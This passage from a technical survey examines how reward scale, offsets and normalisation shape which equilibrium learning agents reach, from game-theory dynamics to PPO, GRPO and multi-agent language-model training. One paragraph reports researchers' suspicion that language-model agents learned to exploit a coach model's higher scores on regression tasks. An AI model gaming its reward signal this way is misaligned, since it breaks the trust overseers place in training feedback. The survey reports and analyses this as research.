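They demonstrate this with the Stag Hunt above. The agents start near the stag equilibrium, explore more and more, and then gradually stop exploring. As the temperature rises, the stable resting point near stag moves towards an unstable one, until the two merge and vanish. The agents then move to the only resting point left, where hare is more likely. When exploration falls back to zero, they stay at hare, although both would get twice the reward at stag.

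Changing the scale at a fixed temperature of 1 has the same effect. At scale 4, the agents can settle at a point where each hunts stag with probability 0.98. Such a point exists only at scales above about 2.76. If a program temporarily halves the rewards, the scale drops to 2 and the agents move to a point where each hunts stag with probability 0.06. When the program restores the original rewards, that probability falls to 0.003 instead of returning to 0.98. The scale and temperature are the same at the end as at the start, so they don't determine the outcome on their own.

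The hare equilibrium attracts the agents here because it is risk-dominant. In a game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the players' losses from deviating alone have the larger product. A player who deviates alone loses 1.5 at the hare equilibrium and 1 at the stag equilibrium, so the products are 2.25 and 1. Leonardos and Piliouras find that when the players agree on which equilibrium is better, both end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium if even one of them explores enough. In a version of Battle of the Sexes, where the players disagree, the result depends on when and how much each player explores.

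Exploration can also help agents reach a better equilibrium. Leonardos and Piliouras started two agents with ten actions each from 100 different points, and the agents settled at various equilibria. After a round of heavy exploration, all 100 pairs moved to the best equilibrium. Leonardos and Piliouras also prove that, depending on the game, exploration can raise or lower the agents' payoffs by an arbitrarily large amount.

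If the scale starts near zero and rises very slowly, the agents begin with random play and follow a continuous path of quantal response equilibria, which in almost all games leads to a single Nash equilibrium. This path can depend on details that don't affect the Nash equilibria. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (Hilbe, 2011) describes a game in which both players get 180 for matching on "high" and 90 for matching on "low", while player 2 also has a safe option. The path leads to "high", but it leads to "low" if player 2's list of actions contains the safe option twice. Random play then picks the safe option half the time instead of a third, and "low" is player 1's better reply to that mix.

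### Learning rules that ignore the scale

A common scale has no effect on some learning rules. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2026) define this property in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* for a single agent that learns after each step the payoff each action would have given. The agent's learning rule is scale-invariant if, for any sequence of payoff vectors u¹, …, uᵀ, multiplying every vector by the same constant c > 0 doesn't change the strategies the rule produces.

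Regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, has this property. After each step, the agent calculates how much more reward each action would have given than its current strategy did on average, and adds the result to that action's running total, called its regret. It then chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret, treating negative regrets as 0. If no regret is positive, it can use any fixed strategy, such as a coin toss.

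Suppose both players in Battle of the Sexes start by tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B. Player 1's expected payoff is 1 from A, 0.5 from B and 0.75 from the coin toss. Its regrets are therefore 0.25 for A and −0.25 for B, so it plays A next. Player 2 plays B for the same reason, so their choices don't match. Player 1 gets 0 but would have got 1 by playing B, so its regret for B rises by 1.

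| After step | Player 1's regrets for A and B | The same at scale 100 | Next probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25, −0.25 | 25, −25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.75 | 25, 75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.19, 0.44 | 119, 44 | 0.73 |

The scale multiplies every regret by 100, but it cancels when the player divides each positive regret by their sum.

The regrets have to start at 0 for this to work, since any other fixed starting values would matter less at a larger scale. Q-learning also depends on its starting values. An agent that starts with all its estimates at zero and always chooses the action with the highest estimate makes the same choices at every scale, because scaling the rewards multiplies all its estimates by the same factor. But the previous section's example, from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that Bertrand and colleagues studied, started from values such as 6 and 8. With these values, their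 theorem guarantees cooperation only if the scale is between about 0.92 and 1.2. At 1.2 or above, the agents defect forever.

Variants of regret matching are the standard way to solve large zero-sum games such as poker, but researchers couldn't fully explain why they work so well. PRM+, the variant that usually performs best in practice, can need a number of steps proportional to 1/ε² to get within ε of an equilibrium, so 10 times the accuracy can take 100 times the steps. Other algorithms were proven to need a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, so 10 times the accuracy takes only 10 times the steps, but they were not scale-invariant.

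Zhang and colleagues treat the size of the regret vector as the inverse of a learning rate, because a new payoff changes the strategy less when the regrets are large. Larger rewards produce proportionally larger regrets, so the smaller learning rate cancels the effect of the larger rewards. In PRM+, the regret vector can also shrink, which makes the steps larger and destabilises the opponent's learning. Their algorithm, IREG-PRM+, adjusts the regrets so that the vector never shrinks.

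They prove that after T iterations of a two-player zero-sum game, the average of each player's strategies is within about 1/T of a Nash equilibrium, and at least one of the T pairs of strategies is within about 1/√T of one. A version of gradient descent that sets its learning rate from its past prediction errors has the same guarantees. In games with several steps, such as poker, their proof requires an equilibrium that reaches every decision point with positive probability. The bounds contain constants that depend on the game and can be large.

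No algorithm was best in all six games tested, which included small versions of poker and Battleship. Simple gradient descent with the right adaptive learning rate did about as well as regret matching. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence for an earlier hypothesis that scale invariance explains much of regret matching's success.

Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games*, improve the guarantee for zero-sum games and extend the approach to games with any number of players. For zero-sum games, they use multiplicative weights with a prediction of the next payoffs and a learning rate of

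√(M / sum of squared changes in both players' payoff vectors),

where M depends only on the number of actions. Multiplying all payoffs by c divides this learning rate by c, so the product of the two stays the same. After T steps, the average strategies are within about D·log(m)/T of a Nash equilibrium, where m is the number of actions and D is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. Zhang and colleagues' bound also gets worse if the first payoffs happen to be close to 0, and this one does not.

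Tsuchiya and colleagues define scale invariance for the agents as a group, with one factor c multiplying every agent's payoffs. This is a weaker requirement than scale invariance for each agent separately, and the difference matters when agents' payoffs are scaled by different factors. Their learning rates use information about the other agents' payoffs, but they also give a version for zero-sum games that doesn't require agents to share this information.

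In games with more than two players or without directly opposed interests, their method brings the average of joint play towards a correlated equilibrium at a rate of log(T)/T. Its convergence bound grows faster with the number of players than the best bound for algorithms that know the scale in advance. It also loses its guarantee if someone tampers with the payoffs the agents observe, whereas the zero-sum method tolerates some tampering.

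### Convergence on average and equilibrium selection

These guarantees mostly concern averages over all of training, not the agents' final strategies. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategies are useful because a program can store and play them. Which equilibrium they approach matters little, because each player gets the same expected payoff in every equilibrium.

In other games, the average of joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, which can be large. In Battle of the Sexes, this set includes all three Nash equilibria and the equilibrium in which both players follow a shared coin toss, so that both choose A or both choose B. Proving that play approaches the set doesn't show which of these equilibria the agents reach.

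If a learning rule is scale-invariant, multiplying all rewards by a common factor does not change which equilibrium the agents reach. When two runs start from the same strategies and differ only in reward scale, the agents play the same strategies at every step and so reach the same outcome, good or bad.

This guarantee applies to agents that know what reward every action would have given. An agent that sees only the reward for the action it took must estimate the others, and any fixed number in that estimate, such as a starting value or a clipping limit, can make learning depend on the scale again. Deep-learning agents usually learn from such estimates and use optimisers that rescale gradients, which cancels part of the scale's effect.

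## Scaling one agent's reward more than another's

Giving each agent its own positive scale also leaves the equilibria unchanged. But unequal scales can make one agent learn faster or more reliably than another, which a common scale can't do. This can change which equilibrium the agents reach, even if their steps are tiny and they know their payoffs exactly. Which agent benefits depends on the learning rule. In Battle of the Sexes, multiplying player 1's payoffs by 1.5 leads to player 1's favourite equilibrium under one standard rule and to player 2's favourite under another.

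### When a larger scale makes an agent faster

In replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory, the probability of each action grows at a relative rate equal to its payoff minus the agent's average payoff. Multiplicative weights follows the same path if its steps are tiny. Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose A, and let k₁ and k₂ be their scales. Before scaling, A is better than B by 3q − 1 for player 1 and by 3p − 2 for player 2, so

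dp/dt = k₁·p(1 − p)(3q − 1)

dq/dt = k₂·q(1 − q)(3p − 2).

If both players start at 0.5 with equal scales, they approach the mixed equilibrium, as they did under the simpler rule in the first section. They would end at (A, A) if p + q started slightly above 1, and at (B, B) if it started slightly below 1. The starting points that lead to an equilibrium make up its basin of attraction, so p = q = 0.5 lies on the boundary between two basins.

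Now multiply player 1's payoffs by 1.5. We can find out where the players end up from a quantity that stays constant as they learn:

C = k₁·ln[q(1 − q)²] − k₂·ln[p²(1 − p)].

Both terms change at the rate k₁k₂(3p − 2)(1 − 3q), so their difference doesn't change. At the start, both logarithms are ln(1/8), or −2.08, so C is −1.04.

Player 1 would stop preferring A only if q fell to 1/3. The first logarithm would then be −1.91, and the second would have to be −1.82 to keep C at −1.04. But the second logarithm's maximum is −1.91, at p = 2/3, so q never reaches 1/3 and player 1 prefers A throughout. When p passes 2/3, q has fallen only to about 0.43. Player 2 then starts to prefer A as well, and the players end at (A, A).

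The same reasoning applies whenever k₁ is larger than k₂, however small the difference. If k₂ is larger, the players end at (B, B). From other starting points, the difference may have to be bigger to change the outcome. The next table shows where the boundary lies if q starts at 0.5 and k₂ is 1.

| Player 1's scale | Players end at (A, A) if p starts above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.46 |
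| 2 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.18 |

If both players already prefer the same action at the start, no choice of positive scales changes the outcome.

Scaling up a player's reward doesn't always lead to its favourite equilibrium. Suppose the players start at p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, which is also on the boundary when the scales are equal. Player 2 rarely chooses A, so player 1 prefers B for now, while player 2 prefers A. With player 1's reward scaled by 1.5, player 1 moves towards B faster than player 2 moves towards A, and they end at (B, B) instead of player 1's favourite, (A, A). A larger scale helps a player reach the action it prefers at the start, before the other player has adapted. Player 1 prefers A at the start if player 2 is equally likely to choose A or B, and in that case a larger scale helps player 1 reach its favourite equilibrium.

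Starting from p = q = 0.5, the argument works for replicator dynamics and for any other rule in which a player's speed is the product of its scale, its payoff advantage, and a positive factor that is the same at p and at 1 − p. Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues study a family of learning rules in potential games that includes replicator dynamics and gradient descent.

### When a larger scale makes an agent more reliable

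*Path to Stochastic Stability* (Jaleel and Shamma, 2018) describes log-linear learning. At each step, one randomly chosen agent revises its action while the others repeat theirs. That agent chooses by softmax, with temperature T, over the payoffs its actions would earn against the others' current actions. If T is low, it nearly always chooses a best response. The probability of choosing an action whose payoff is ℓ below the best is roughly exp(−ℓ/T), so large mistakes are far rarer than small ones.

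These agents never settle permanently, because a mistake can always dislodge them. But as T approaches 0, they spend nearly all their time at certain outcomes, which researchers call stochastically stable.

In Battle of the Sexes at (A, A), player 1 loses 2k₁ in reward by mistakenly switching to B, and player 2 loses k₂ by doing the same. If the other player revises next, its best response is to switch to B too, so the players reach (B, B) without another mistake. The minimum loss needed to leave (A, A) is therefore min(2k₁, k₂). By the same reasoning, the minimum loss needed to leave (B, B) is min(k₁, 2k₂). At low temperatures, the players spend most of their time at the equilibrium with the larger minimum loss.

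| k₁ | k₂ | Cost of leaving (A, A) | Cost of leaving (B, B) | Where the players spend most time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Equal time at each |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | (B, B) |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 | (B, B) |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | (A, A) |

Multiplying player 1's payoffs by 1.5 now leads to player 2's favourite equilibrium, (B, B). At a temperature of 0.1, the players spend about 147 times as long there as at (A, A).

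The direction reverses because scaling affects the two rules differently. In replicator dynamics, it makes player 1 adapt faster. In log-linear learning, player 1 still revises half the time but makes fewer mistakes. Each player is most likely to make a mistake at the equilibrium where its payoff is lower, because it loses less by switching. At (B, B), scaling raises player 1's loss from switching from 1 to 1.5, so (B, B) lasts longer. At (A, A), most mistakes come from player 2, whose payoffs haven't changed.

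Revising more often, say twice as often as the other player, would not have this effect here by itself. At low temperatures, moving between the equilibria in either direction takes one mistake by one player and then a revision by the other. Changing how often each player revises therefore changes the rates of moving in both directions by the same factor. *Priority Coordination Games* (2026) examines log-linear learning at high temperatures, where choices are nearly random. In that case, to a first approximation, how often players revise affects the long-run distribution only if the game isn't a potential game.

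Log-linear learners resemble the patient learners that Wang and Wu study. With both, play can shift in favour of the agent with lower converted returns.

Training may end before these long-run results apply. With a temperature of 0.1 and k₁ = 1.5, the players take about 88,000 steps on average to move from (A, A) to (B, B), and about 13 million to move back. Jaleel and Shamma note that short-run behaviour can matter just as much for engineered systems with a limited lifetime. If training stopped after 10,000 steps, the players would probably still be at the first equilibrium they reached.

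### Potential games with unequal scales

Jaleel and Shamma explain that in a potential game, the long-run probability of an outcome under log-linear learning is proportional to exp(f/T). Here T is the temperature, and f is a function that changes by the same amount as a player's reward when that player alone switches actions. At low temperatures, the agents therefore spend nearly all their time where f is highest. Battle of the Sexes with equal scales is a potential game, and its two pure equilibria tie for the highest f.

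Scaling the agents' rewards unequally turns an exact potential game, where all the weights are 1, into a weighted potential game with the same potential function f, and f no longer predicts where the agents end up. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010) prove in *The logit-response dynamics* that agents can fail to select the outcome with the highest f when the game is not an exact potential game.

Another matching game shows how this happens. If both players choose A, player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets 3. If both choose B, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 4. If their choices differ, both get 0. This is an exact potential game with potential f equal to 5 at (A, A), 4 at (B, B), 2 if each player chooses their own favourite and 0 if each chooses the other's favourite.

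With equal scales, the player more likely to leave (A, A) by mistake loses 3 by doing so, and the player more likely to leave (B, B) loses 2. The players therefore spend most of their time at (A, A), where f is highest. If we double player 1's payoffs, the loss at (A, A) is still 3, because player 2 is the one likely to make a mistake there. But the loss at (B, B) rises to 4, so the players spend most of their time at (B, B). In the original payoffs, player 1 now gets 2 instead of 5, and the players' total falls from 8 to 6.

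In some games, unequal scales don't change the long-run outcome. In the previous section's Stag Hunt, leaving the stag equilibrium means giving up reward equal to the smaller of k₁ and k₂, and leaving the hare equilibrium means giving up 1.5 times as much. The players therefore spend most of their time at the hare equilibrium, whatever the scales.

Scaling also doesn't prevent log-linear learners from reaching an equilibrium in games like these. In *On the convergence of logit-response to (strict) Nash equilibria*, Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2017) consider games in which players can reach a strict equilibrium from any outcome by taking turns best-responding. They prove that only strict equilibria are stochastically stable in these games, even if several players sometimes revise at once, as long as each player sometimes revises alone. The result still holds under positive scaling because best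 responses don't change, but the result doesn't determine which strict equilibrium the players reach.

*Log-linear dynamics and local potential* (Okada and Tercieux, 2012) also examines how log-linear learning depends on the size of payoffs. For two-player, two-action games, Okada and Tercieux modify the learning rule so that it selects the maximiser of a generalised potential even when the players have different positive weights.

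### Gradually less random choices

Compte (2025), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, studies softmax players whose precision, the inverse of temperature, increases over time. Precision starts at 0, where the players choose completely at random, and rises in small steps as long as their responses to each other settle down. If their responses become unstable, precision stops rising, and the choice probabilities at that point are the model's prediction. Multiplying all players' payoffs by the same factor changes the precision at which this happens but not the predicted probabilities. Scaling only one player's payoffs can change the probabilities too.

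Compte tests unequal reward scales in a version of the centipede game, where each of two players picks a date from 1 to 100 on which to exit. The prize equals the earlier date. The player who exits first gets 70% of it and the other gets 30%, or they split it equally if they pick the same date. The average exit date is 51.96 when both players' payoffs have the same scale. When player 2's payoffs are halved, the average is 51.99 for player 1 and 51.9 for player 2.

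Compte chose games with only one equilibrium outcome, so changing the scale couldn't lead to a different equilibrium. Applying the same procedure to Battle of the Sexes gives a much larger effect. With equal scales, precision stops rising at about 1.4, when player 1 chooses A with probability 0.58 and player 2 chooses it with probability 0.42. If player 1's payoffs are multiplied by 1.5, precision can rise without limit, and both players end up choosing A.

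Compte's players choose by softmax, as log-linear learners do, but changing the reward scale has the same effect as in replicator dynamics. Both players begin by choosing at random, and player 1 prefers A against a random opponent. Because player 1's reward scale is larger, it starts to favor A while player 2 is still choosing almost at random. The next table compares the three rules.

| Learning rule | Equal scales | Player 1's payoffs multiplied by 1.5 |
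|---|---|---|
| Replicator dynamics from p = q = 0.5 | Mixed equilibrium | (A, A) |
| Replicator dynamics from p = 0.8, q = 0.2 | Mixed equilibrium | (B, B) |
| Log-linear learning with rare mistakes | Equal time at (A, A) and (B, B) | (B, B) |
| Softmax with rising precision | Stops while still fairly random | (A, A) |

### Resting points that are not equilibria

Unequal scales can also determine whether agents settle at a point that isn't an equilibrium at all. Suppose player 1 chooses a number x and player 2 chooses a number y, both between −1 and 1. Their payoffs are

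u₁ = 0.25x² + √2·xy and u₂ = −0.5y² − √2·xy.

Each player moves its number in the direction that raises its own payoff, at a speed proportional to the slope and to its scale:

dx/dt = k₁(0.5x + √2·y)

dy/dt = k₂(−√2·x − y).

If both numbers are 0, both slopes are 0, so neither player moves. But when y = 0, player 1's payoff is 0.25x², so x = 0 is its worst choice. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, player 2 chooses 0 and player 1 picks −1 or 1 with equal probability, which gives player 1 a payoff of 0.25 instead of 0.

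The players can still be drawn to 0. If x rises above 0, player 2 gains by lowering y. Once y is low enough, player 1 gains by lowering x, and the players circle around 0. Player 1's term 0.5x pushes them away from 0, while player 2's term −y pulls them back towards it.

Under a standard test, the players converge to 0 if the sum of these two effects, 0.5k₁ − k₂, is negative and the determinant of the equations, −0.5k₁k₂ + 2k₁k₂ = 1.5k₁k₂, is positive. The determinant is always positive, so they converge exactly when k₁ is less than 2k₂. With k₁ = k₂ = 1, they spiral in towards 0, and with k₁ = 3 and k₂ = 1, they spiral away from it. Neither pair of scales leads to the Nash equilibrium, because this learning rule doesn't let player 1 randomise.

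Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) prove more generally in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* that gradient learning can converge to points that aren't Nash equilibria, which they call "artifacts of the players' algorithms". They also prove that gradient learning almost always avoids some Nash equilibria. In their experiments, policy gradient avoided the equilibrium in many linear quadratic games, a standard test for multi-agent learning.

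*Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues, 2020) examines two players with different learning rates, which have the same effect here as different reward scales. If each player chooses a single number, a Nash equilibrium that attracts nearby players at equal rates also attracts them at unequal rates. At such an equilibrium, each player's own term pulls inwards. Changing the scales makes these pulls stronger or weaker, but it can't turn either into a push or change the sign of the determinant. This result doesn't cover the point at 0 in the example, because player 1's term pushes outwards there.

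The protection can fail if a player chooses more than one number. Suppose player 1 chooses x and z and player 2 chooses y, with no limits on any of them, and the payoffs are

u₁ = −0.5x² − 0.05z² + 2xy + 2zy and u₂ = −0.5y² + 2xy − 2zy.

The only Nash equilibrium has all three numbers at 0, and each player's choice there is strictly better than any other. With k₁ = 1, the players converge to it only if

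(1.1 + k₂)(0.1 + 1.1k₂) > 3.7k₂,

which holds when k₂ is below about 0.05 or above about 2.1. So they reach the equilibrium if k₂ is 3 but spiral away from it if k₂ is 1. This matters for deep learning, where each agent adjusts many parameters at once.

Unequal scaling is safer in some types of game. In *Vector Action Spaces*, a companion paper from the same year, Chasnov and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games, every Nash equilibrium of the kind they study attracts nearby players at all learning rates. They also prove that in potential games, gradient learning can be stable only at Nash equilibria. Battle of the Sexes is a potential game, and under replicator dynamics, unequal scales change its outcome only by moving the boundary between the basins of (A, A) and (B, B). They don't create a new resting point or make either equilibrium unstable.

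### Can developers undo the change by retuning?

In replicator dynamics, multiplicative weights and plain policy gradient, reward scale acts like a learning rate, so developers can cancel the effect of unequal scales by tuning each agent's learning rate. If player 1's payoffs are 1.5 times as large, dividing its learning rate by 1.5 restores the original path exactly. The same correction works in both examples with continuous choices.

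This also holds when rewards are noisy, since the learning rate multiplies the noise along with the rest of the reward. *The emergence of rational behavior in the presence of stochastic perturbations* (2009) makes this point about replicator dynamics with random disturbances. In some games without noise, a higher learning rate makes players reach equilibrium sooner. With noise, the benefit is smaller because the higher rate also amplifies the disturbances.

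Other rules need a different correction. The next table shows how to restore the original behaviour after multiplying one agent's rewards by k.

| Learning rule | Correction for that agent |
|---|---|
| Replicator dynamics, multiplicative weights, plain policy gradient | Divide the learning rate by k |
| Log-linear learning | Multiply the temperature by k |
| Policy gradient with an entropy bonus | Divide the learning rate by k and multiply the bonus by k |
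| Q-learning with softmax | Multiply the temperature and the starting values by k |
| Regret matching with regrets that start at 0 | None |

In Q-learning, lowering the learning rate doesn't cancel the scaling. The agent's estimates still move towards returns k times as large, only more slowly, so its choices still become less random than with the original rewards.

Regret matching needs no correction when agents' rewards are scaled differently, because each agent's scale cancels separately. The method by Tsuchiya and colleagues can handle only a scale shared by all agents.

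Retuning the learning rate can also create the imbalance between agents that it was meant to remove. Many deep-learning optimisers, such as Adam, divide each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which already cancels most of a constant reward scale. If a developer also divides the learning rate by k, the agent learns about k times more slowly than before.

Developers sometimes can't correct for reward scaling in one agent alone. If two agents share a neural network, they usually share a learning rate too. Lowering it slows both agents, and the one with larger rewards still has more influence on the network. Developers also have to know the scaling factor, which can keep changing during training if the program normalises each agent's rewards separately.

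Even a perfect correction only restores the outcome for the original units, which may be arbitrary. In Battle of the Sexes, the tie at p = q = 0.5 depends on giving player 1 payoffs of 2 and 1. Payoffs of 3 and 1.5 would describe the same preferences and have the same equilibria, but the players would have ended at (A, A) without any further scaling. Nothing in the game makes either outcome the correct one.

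## Reward normalisation in deep multi-agent training

The normalisation built into many deep-learning programs can cancel a fixed reward scale or offset. But its statistics change as the agents learn, so the correction also changes and can affect which equilibrium they reach.

### The main schemes

Many of these programs train an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the return. An action's advantage is roughly the return that followed it minus the critic's prediction. The next table shows four common ways to normalise. In the table, std is the standard deviation and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

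| Scheme | Formula | Source of the statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Running return scaling | r / (std(G) + ε) | Rolling discounted sums G of past rewards |
| Value-target normalisation | (Y − μ) / σ | Recent returns Y that the critic learns to predict |
| Batch advantage normalisation | (A − mean(A)) / (std(A) + ε) | All advantages A in the current batch |
| Group normalisation | (r − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε) | Several attempts at the same task |

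*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) describes running return scaling as part of the standard implementation of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. That implementation also clips rewards, usually to [−5, 5] or [−10, 10].

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) introduced Pop-Art, a well-known form of value-target normalisation. Whenever Pop-Art updates μ and σ, it also adjusts the critic's last layer so that the predictions stay the same in the original units. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) uses the same statistics to normalise the actor's updates. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), agents playing Capture the Flag collected more reward with Pop-Art, so the researchers used it for all their agents.

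Batch advantage normalisation is also common in multi-agent work. For example, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) use it in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* to train teams of agents that share a reward and, in most tasks, a network.

Group normalisation comes from GRPO, a method for training language models without a critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the others in the group. Some versions subtract the group's mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026, *From Absolute to Relative*).

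### Which changes cancel

Suppose a set of rewards has mean m and standard deviation s. If we multiply every reward by α > 0 and add c, the mean becomes αm + c and the standard deviation becomes αs. The normalised reward is then

(αr + c − αm − c) / (αs + ε) = (r − m) / (s + ε/α).

The offset has disappeared, and the scale remains only in ε/α, which is usually negligible. For example, with s = 0.5 and ε = 10⁻⁶, we would have to shrink the rewards by a factor of a million to reduce the normalised values to a third of their original size.

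If the program normalises each agent's advantages separately, it also cancels unequal reward scales. In the previous section, multiplying player 1's payoffs by 1.5 in Battle of the Sexes led players who started at p = q = 0.5 to (A, A). With separate normalisation, they approach the mixed equilibrium again, as they did with the original payoffs. If the program instead divides both players' advantages by the same standard deviation, player 1's payoffs are still scaled up by 1.5 relative to player 2's, and the players end at (A, A).

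Return scaling with running statistics cancels a fixed reward scale but not an offset, because it doesn't subtract a mean. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) note in *Return-based Scaling* that an offset also gives the critic more to learn, because the critic must then estimate how long each episode will last.

If the agents control the length of the episode, subtracting the mean return doesn't remove a per-step offset either. In the Stay or Leave game, an offset of 0.2 made staying forever better than leaving at once, and normalising the two returns doesn't reverse that order.

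### How the correction changes during training

Dividing an agent's rewards by a standard deviation is the same as multiplying them by the inverse of that standard deviation, which we can call the agent's effective scale. The standard deviation depends on how all the agents currently behave. The next table shows the effective scales in Battle of the Sexes as the players move towards (A, A), if the program normalises each player separately and uses batches large enough to estimate the statistics accurately.

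| Both players' probability of A | Player 1's effective scale | Player 2's effective scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.99 | 3.6 | 7.2 |

Both scales end up much larger than at the start, because the rewards vary less once the players nearly always match. Player 2's scale becomes twice player 1's, because player 2 gets half as much as player 1 at (A, A).

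In this game, the drift doesn't move the boundary between the two basins of attraction. The boundary is the line p + q = 1, where both players' rewards have the same standard deviation.

That changes if player 1 gets an extra 3 whenever player 2 chooses A. The invariance theorem covers this bonus, and the bonus doesn't change the exact policy gradient. But it raises the standard deviation of player 1's rewards at p = q = 0.5 from 0.83 to 1.92, so after normalisation player 1 learns less than half as fast as player 2. The standard deviation of player 1's rewards stays more than twice that of player 2's along the relevant part of the old boundary, so with small steps the players end at (B, B). Without normalisation, they would have approached the mixed equilibrium. Normalising each agent separately has removed the effect of a fixed scale but made the outcome depend on the bonus, which doesn't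 change the equilibria either.

### Different corrections in different situations

Group normalisation divides by a separate standard deviation for each prompt. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 1 when four of eight answers are correct, and 2.65 when only one is. Without the division, these advantages would be 0.5 and 0.875, so dividing puts more weight on rare successes.

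This matters when one network has to handle many situations, because an update for one situation also affects its behaviour in others. In an extreme case, an agent can't tell two situations apart. In the first, which occurs 40% of the time, action A gives a reward of 10 and B gives 0. In the second, A gives 0 and B gives 1. A's average reward is 4 and B's is 0.6. If the program normalises each situation separately, A's lead in the first situation becomes as large as B's lead in the second. The second situation is more common, so the agent learns to choose B.

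The agent's final policy is then not a best response to its original rewards. The same problem arose earlier with Markov games, where the scale must be the same in every state to preserve the equilibria.

Dividing separately for each prompt can still help training. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) treats the division as a way to adapt the step size, which should be useful when prompts differ a lot.

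### Small differences become large updates

If four answers get rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the best one has a normalised advantage of 1.73. If they get 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the best one has the same advantage, even if the 0.01 difference is only scoring noise.

*OR Else* (2026) uses a version of the formula that divides by the standard deviation or by a fixed minimum δ, whichever is larger. With δ = 0.1, the best answer's advantage in the second group falls from 1.73 to 0.075. But the minimum makes the advantage depend on the reward scale again. Multiplying all four rewards by 100 raises the standard deviation above the minimum, and the advantage returns to 1.73.

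If all the rewards in a group are exactly equal, every advantage is 0 and the group has no effect on the update. Niu and colleagues found that this became more common as a model improved at tasks with right and wrong answers. Late in training, fewer than 40% of prompts had both correct and wrong answers.

### One correction for the team or one per agent

Training several agents also requires choosing which agents' rewards to normalise together. Li, Ren and Yan (2026), in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, normalise across all agents and tasks. They train teams of three language-model agents that work in sequence, while another model, the coach, scores each action. They avoid group normalisation, which compares attempts at the same prompt, because an agent's prompt includes what earlier agents wrote and so differs between attempts at the same task.

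Subtracting a single mean reward across all tasks leaves differences between tasks in the advantages. In Li and colleagues' data-science experiment, the coach gave higher scores on regression tasks than on classification tasks. The team's success on regression tasks stayed at its peak of 87.5% in later training, while its success on classification tasks fell from 56.2% to 43.8%. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to exploit the coach's preference. With a single mean, ordinary work on a regression task could get a positive advantage, while equally good work on a classification task got a negative one. Subtracting a separate mean for each type of task would remove this difference.

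*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares normalising rewards over the whole team with normalising them separately for each agent. All agents in a team get the same reward for the final result, but their reward statistics differ because they don't all act in every attempt, or equally often. For example, a search agent that acts mainly on difficult questions is involved in more failures.

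Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation over the whole group of attempts, and let μₖ and σₖ be the same statistics over only the steps where agent k acts. Feng and colleagues show that normalising with μ and σ multiplies the average squared size of the agent's gradient by

[σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²] / σ²,

apart from a correction that they find is usually much smaller.

Suppose seven of eight attempts succeed, and the search agent acts only three times, twice in the failed attempt and once in a successful one. The team's mean reward is 0.875, while the search agent's is 0.33. The factor is 4.7 if the program normalises with the team's mean and standard deviation, and 1 if it uses the agent's own.

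Feng and colleagues also prove that the gradient would grow without limit if this factor did. The factor is bounded when group size is fixed, because no squared normalised reward in a group of N attempts can exceed N − 1. This limit is 7 in their mathematics experiments and 4 in their search experiments. A severalfold increase could still disrupt training.

In the mathematics experiments, a solver proposes answers and a verifier accepts them or asks for another attempt. In the search experiments, a verifier decides whether to call a search agent for more evidence or an answer agent to finish. The next table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

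| Task and model | Do agents share one model? | Normalised over the team | Normalised per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | Yes | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | No | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | Yes | 57.8 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | No | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | No | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 41.5 | 42.5 |
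| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | No | 28.0 | 43.8 |

Normalising per agent gave better results in every row and removed most of the sudden jumps in gradient size. Feng and colleagues report overall relative gains of 5.6% in mathematics and 15.2% in search, or about 3 and 5 percentage points. Most of the gain in search comes from the last row, and the other three search rows improve by less than 2 points on average.

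In the last row, the team trained with a single normaliser learned never to call the search agent. This resembles the coordination failures in earlier sections, where agents with a common interest settled on a worse outcome. But Feng and colleagues didn't test whether either team had reached an equilibrium, so the team may instead have failed to converge.

In this setting, using each agent's own mean alone raised the score from 28.0 to 39.1, and using each agent's own standard deviation alone raised it from 28.0 to 42.9. Dividing by the agent's own standard deviation therefore seems to matter more here than subtracting its own mean.

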